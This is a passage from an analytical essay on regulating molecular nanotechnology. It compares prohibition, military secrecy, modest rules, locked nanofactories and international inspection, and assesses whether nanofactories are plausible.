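These incentives could influence an ordinary company, but a secret weapons programme doesn't need insurance or customers. Under the 2006 version, researchers, companies and governments are also supposed to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. A company that was hiding violations, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions, would presumably give itself a 5.

In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) expects people to ignore rules they find too restrictive, and he accepts that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" can get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He hopes later versions of the guidelines will be specific enough to enforce by law, perhaps through unpredictable inspections followed by swift penalties.

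The Guidelines nearly shaped American law in 2003. Freitas and Merkle report that the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of standards for safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, encryption and the distribution of molecular manufacturing. The final act called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible.

### Prohibition, secrecy or modest regulation

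Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compared three policies, which were to prohibit the technology, to keep it inside the military, or to regulate it modestly while civilian research continued in the open. He wasn't a neutral judge. He had helped to draft the Guidelines, and he sat on the Foresight Institute's board, according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Regulation?*

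Reynolds found four problems with prohibition. A narrow ban on assemblers would miss the research that leads to them, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could conceal the work, since the microscopes it needs are inexpensive and often home-made. Officials would have to approve much harmless research in advance. He also argued that a ban has to be perfect, because one that stopped 99.999% of the research could still leave a few rogue states with a monopoly and everyone else without defences.

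The last argument depends on how many groups would try to evade the ban. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 0.001% chance of evading it, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one did, and that group might still fail. A ban that effective would be well worth having. Reynolds's first two problems are more convincing because they explain why no real ban would be close to 99.999% effective.

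Reynolds used American atomic secrets to show what military control of nanotechnology could look like. Some of these secrets are "born classified", meaning they are secret as soon as anyone thinks of them. In 1953 a scientist who had worked on the wartime bomb asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to hold calculations he had done in his own laboratory. He no longer had a security clearance and officials would not give him one, so he had broken the law by doing the calculations. Reynolds expected a secret nanotechnology programme to be less reliable than an open one, because fewer people would find its mistakes. He also feared that officials could ration its medical benefits, perhaps offering political supporters treatments for ageing that the public didn't know about.

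He preferred the approach biologists had taken to genetic engineering. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in certain experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to develop safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and many private companies followed them voluntarily. The feared epidemics did not occur, and genetic engineering grew into a large industry.

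But those rules were meant to help scientists who wanted to avoid accidents. Reynolds writes that the real problem with nanotechnology is abuse, and a professional code does little to restrain someone who intends harm. Voluntary screening of DNA orders, for example, left gaps at smaller suppliers. To address abuse, he considers licences, export controls and built-in safety features, and he accepts that all of them would be incomplete.

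His best argument for modest rules comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that very strict laws often lead to little regulation. Congress required such strict limits on toxic substances in the workplace that the responsible agency had regulated only ten of them by 1990.

### The Nanodot debate

Supporters of nanotechnology had already argued over many of these choices on Nanodot, the Foresight Institute's discussion site. Reynolds (2001), in *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology*, lists the site among his sources of ideas. Chris Phoenix began the debate with an essay, "Can we have 'some' regulation of nanotech?" It is undated, but the Foresight Institute listed it just above a notice for a talk on 14 February 2001, so he almost certainly posted it in the first half of that month. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech regulation*, which soon followed, summarises the replies.

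Phoenix wanted to avoid both a lack of rules and total control. Without rules, he expected an arms race, and he feared that computer crime would become physical, so that the kind of teenager who then spread computer viruses could kill people. Total control would probably mean watching everyone or destroying the world's technological base. He thought a temporary rule might do more good than harm, and said in the discussion that it would give people time to prepare defences, education and social institutions.

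A simple model shows when buying time works. Let h be the chance that somebody builds an uncontrolled factory in a given year, and T the number of years that defenders need. The chance that they finish first is

(1 − h)^T.

If rules cut h from 20% to 5% and the defences take five years, the chance of finishing them in time rises from 33% to 77%. If the defences take 30 years, the chance is only 21% even with the rules. Phoenix's argument therefore holds even with a good deal of rule-breaking, but it depends on defenders having a realistic plan. Chris Weider, another participant, pointed out that people can't build a defence against a threat they haven't imagined.

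Temporary rules may also outlast their purpose. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott observe in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* that Congress may leave a law unchanged for years or even decades. They suggest a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, or compulsory regular reviews. A review seems safer for a machine this dangerous, because a sunset clause could end the controls before the defences were ready.

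Robert Bradbury thought regulation was impossible because "Verification requires complete disassembly!" He was right that finished products are hard to check. A cubic centimetre of material contains 125 trillion cubes 200 nanometres wide, the size of the blocks in Phoenix's later factory design, and any of them could hide an assembler. An instrument that checked a million cubes a second would take four years to examine them all. But regulators can instead supervise the factory and its records, or measure what a product does, as the university team did with Volkswagen's cars. Bradbury's objection is much stronger for goods from a factory that no inspector has seen.

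Mark Gubrud, who had written about nanotechnology and military competition, argued that even imperfect regulation could prevent an arms race. He distinguished "symmetric" threats, such as those between rival armed forces, from "asymmetric" ones, such as those from small rogue groups. His argument is plausible for symmetric threats. A government that arms because it fears a rival can relax if it sees that the rival isn't arming on a large scale, and a few hidden weapons would seldom decide a war between major powers.

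Self-copying factories weaken this argument, because a single hidden factory with enough power and raw material could become thousands within a week. Inspectors who could detect only large arsenals might get only a few days' warning. A treaty would have to limit factories as well as weapons, and inspectors would need to monitor electricity supplies.

Gubrud also thought it risky to rely on a technological lead. Phoenix had tentatively assumed that a one-year lead would make the laggards "mostly harmless". Gubrud's objection seems right, because a lead protects other people only while it lasts and if they can trust the leader.

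Two other participants thought that a single leak would defeat any rule. Louis Kammerer wrote that one person could give the whole world access, and someone calling himself Kadamose expected one "pirate" with an assembler to change the world overnight. "Overnight" is too fast, since even Phoenix's later plan needed weeks to get from one assembler to a full-sized factory. They were probably right that such a secret would eventually get out. But this doesn't defeat Phoenix's case for delay, because a leak after 20 years of work on defences would do less harm than one in the first year.

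### Tight rules, loose rules and independent projects

One of Phoenix's starting assumptions was that a black market would give people a strong incentive to develop unregulated nanotechnology. If tight rules kept cheap goods and medicines from people who knew a nanofactory could make them, some of those people would pay for an uncontrolled machine. A group that built one would bypass every built-in control. Loose rules would remove much of that demand but let more of the dangerous products through.

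Phoenix and Treder hoped to escape this dilemma by getting their locked factory to the public quickly, so that few people would have a reason to pay for a second project. They wrote that it "could be deployed and used widely". Forrest had similarly reasoned that if anyone could use a sealed laboratory, there would be little incentive to develop assemblers outside one, provided that inventors had some way to turn their designs into products.

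Whether wide access is safer than tight rules depends heavily on how hard the factories' built-in lock is to crack. Suppose that under tight rules 100 groups would try to build their own factory over ten years, each with a 1% chance of success. Suppose also that wide access would satisfy 90 of those groups but put a million locked factories in private hands.

| Policy | Chance that a given locked factory is cracked in ten years | Chance of at least one uncontrolled factory |
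| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight rules | no factories in private hands | 63% |
| Wide access | one in ten million | 18% |
| Wide access | one in a million | 67% |

The figures are invented and calculated as if each attempt were independent, but they show that wide access could greatly reduce the danger if the lock is excellent and slightly increase it if the lock is only very good. Craver's block-joining machines would lower the risk, because cracking one wouldn't give someone a full factory.

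Wide access would also do least to discourage the most dangerous groups, because a locked factory would satisfy people who want cheap medicine but not a government that wants forbidden weapons. If the ten remaining groups were well-funded weapons programmes, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall risk would be 86% under tight rules and 68% with wide access and the better lock. Phoenix and Treder's policy would still reduce the risk, but most of it would remain.

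### Abuse of the approval authority

If nearly everything came from controlled nanofactories, the people who approved designs would have enormous power. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, warns that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched" and that a sensible policy has to weigh private abuse of the technology against government abuse of both technology and regulation.

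Forrest expected the owners of his secure factories to gain an instant monopoly on virtually every product, because nobody else could make things as cheaply. He proposed regulating the factories as public utilities, like an electricity network, and giving individuals and companies a legal right to use them. Users would pay for the safety review, and a design based on approved parts would pass quickly. He admitted he didn't know how to decide which products should come first. The queue might be short, though, since a secure factory could make one limited assembler that would then make the product in any quantity.

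The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey (2007), in *Minimizing the harm of nanotech regulation*, worried about pressure from existing manufacturers. He expected the risk of weapons to be the main justification for regulation, and thought that companies with expensive factories would use it as a pretext to stop manufacturing from becoming as cheap as software. A rule against dangerous materials, for instance, might also keep out a cheaper car. He proposed creating a rival interest group in advance, made up of high-street shops that would copy and print solid objects, perhaps starting with shoes fitted to a scan of the customer's feet. These shops could later install molecular assemblers, and they would have good reason to lobby for public access.

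The 3D printing industry is rather like this, and its behaviour only partly supports McCluskey. The Association of 3D Printing backed the gun-blocking laws in New York and California even though its chairman expected them to fail. A trade body may accept a control that its members can tolerate, however much it burdens their customers. McCluskey's account of the problem is easier to believe than his solution, because established companies often do gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to meet.

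One country's rules would not bind others. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, called for international agencies that could inspect laboratories and whose findings could trigger anything from economic sanctions to military force. He supported Phoenix and Treder's locked factories as one part of this system. He also wanted automated monitoring, such as satellites to detect heat from runaway nanomachines, and a special tax on companies to pay for research into safer designs.

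Hughes gives plenty of evidence against his own proposal. He concedes that monitoring systems "can inevitably be deceived" and that inspections anywhere at any time lose much of their value when a dangerous laboratory can be very small. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections. (Hughes wrongly writes that it withdrew from the convention itself.) He also reports complaints that the international body for food standards consults companies far more than public health groups, so McCluskey's problem could recur on a larger scale.

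Hughes believed there was no alternative to a world authority. He may be right that national rules are not enough, but such an authority would need powers that governments have refused to give existing nuclear and biological inspectors. He thought open societies would make its work easier, because trade unions and campaigners can raise the alarm about a secret laboratory. That would help least in closed countries, where he expected the main threats to arise.

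Dividing the authority would reduce the danger of a monopoly. But if a nanofactory accepted designs approved by any one of five national offices, the most lenient office would in effect set the rules for everyone. If it needed approval from all five, each government could block a product to protect its own industry.

Remote shutdown would give even more power to whoever held the switch, since they could stop another country from making food and medicine. A government that feared this would have a strong reason to build its own factory, the kind of independent project the authority was supposed to prevent. Forrest's right of access and a limit on shutdowns would therefore also make the control more secure.

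### How plausible is a nanofactory?

The study that Congress narrowed in 2003 produced one of the few official assessments of whether the technology could work. According to a 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences devoted four pages to the question and reached no firm conclusion. The Academy's report identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for predicting what future factories could do. It recommended funding experiments.

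Britain's Royal Society was dismissive because it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that this criticism applied to a nanofactory, because the criticism seemed to be about the free-moving assemblers in Drexler's early work. The Royal Society cited the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, whose doubts appear in Foresight Institute's *Another venture capitalist speaks out on nanotech* (2001). He asked how anyone would power an assembler, give it instructions and make it strong enough to break chemical bonds. Phoenix's factory design proposes ways to supply power and instructions, but only experiments can show whether its fabricators could do the chemistry.

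Open Philanthropy spoke to five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and most of them thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version capable of changing society might be developed in less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. In 2015 there was no focused research programme and no agreement on how to proceed. Drexler favoured starting with biological molecules such as DNA, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more hopeful about moving atoms with microscopes.

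Some optimistic forecasts of molecular manufacturing have already proved wrong. In December 2001, Phoenix told Nanotechnology Now (2001) that it would probably arrive around 2008. The estimates that Forrest collected in 1989 ranged from 2000 to 2030, and even the latest of those dates is only about four years away.

The 18-atom pattern that Cowie and colleagues built in Ottawa by the microscope route is newer evidence. It makes the basic chemistry more credible, at least for carbon on cold silicon, but it provides little evidence on whether trillions of machines could work together at room temperature. A household nanofactory within ten years still looks unlikely. But AI could speed up the research, so the timelines people gave in 2015 deserve less weight now.

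Detailed legislation would be premature while nobody knows which design might work. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* makes a similar point, noting that existing nanotechnology raises mostly familiar concerns, such as whether tiny particles are toxic. The people Open Philanthropy consulted thought that anyone following the field closely would very probably notice a dangerous capability approaching, unless a government developed it in secret. Someone does have to watch, though, and Forrest's rule that developers must notify a regulator before they build a self-copying machine would impose almost no burden until one of them was ready to try.
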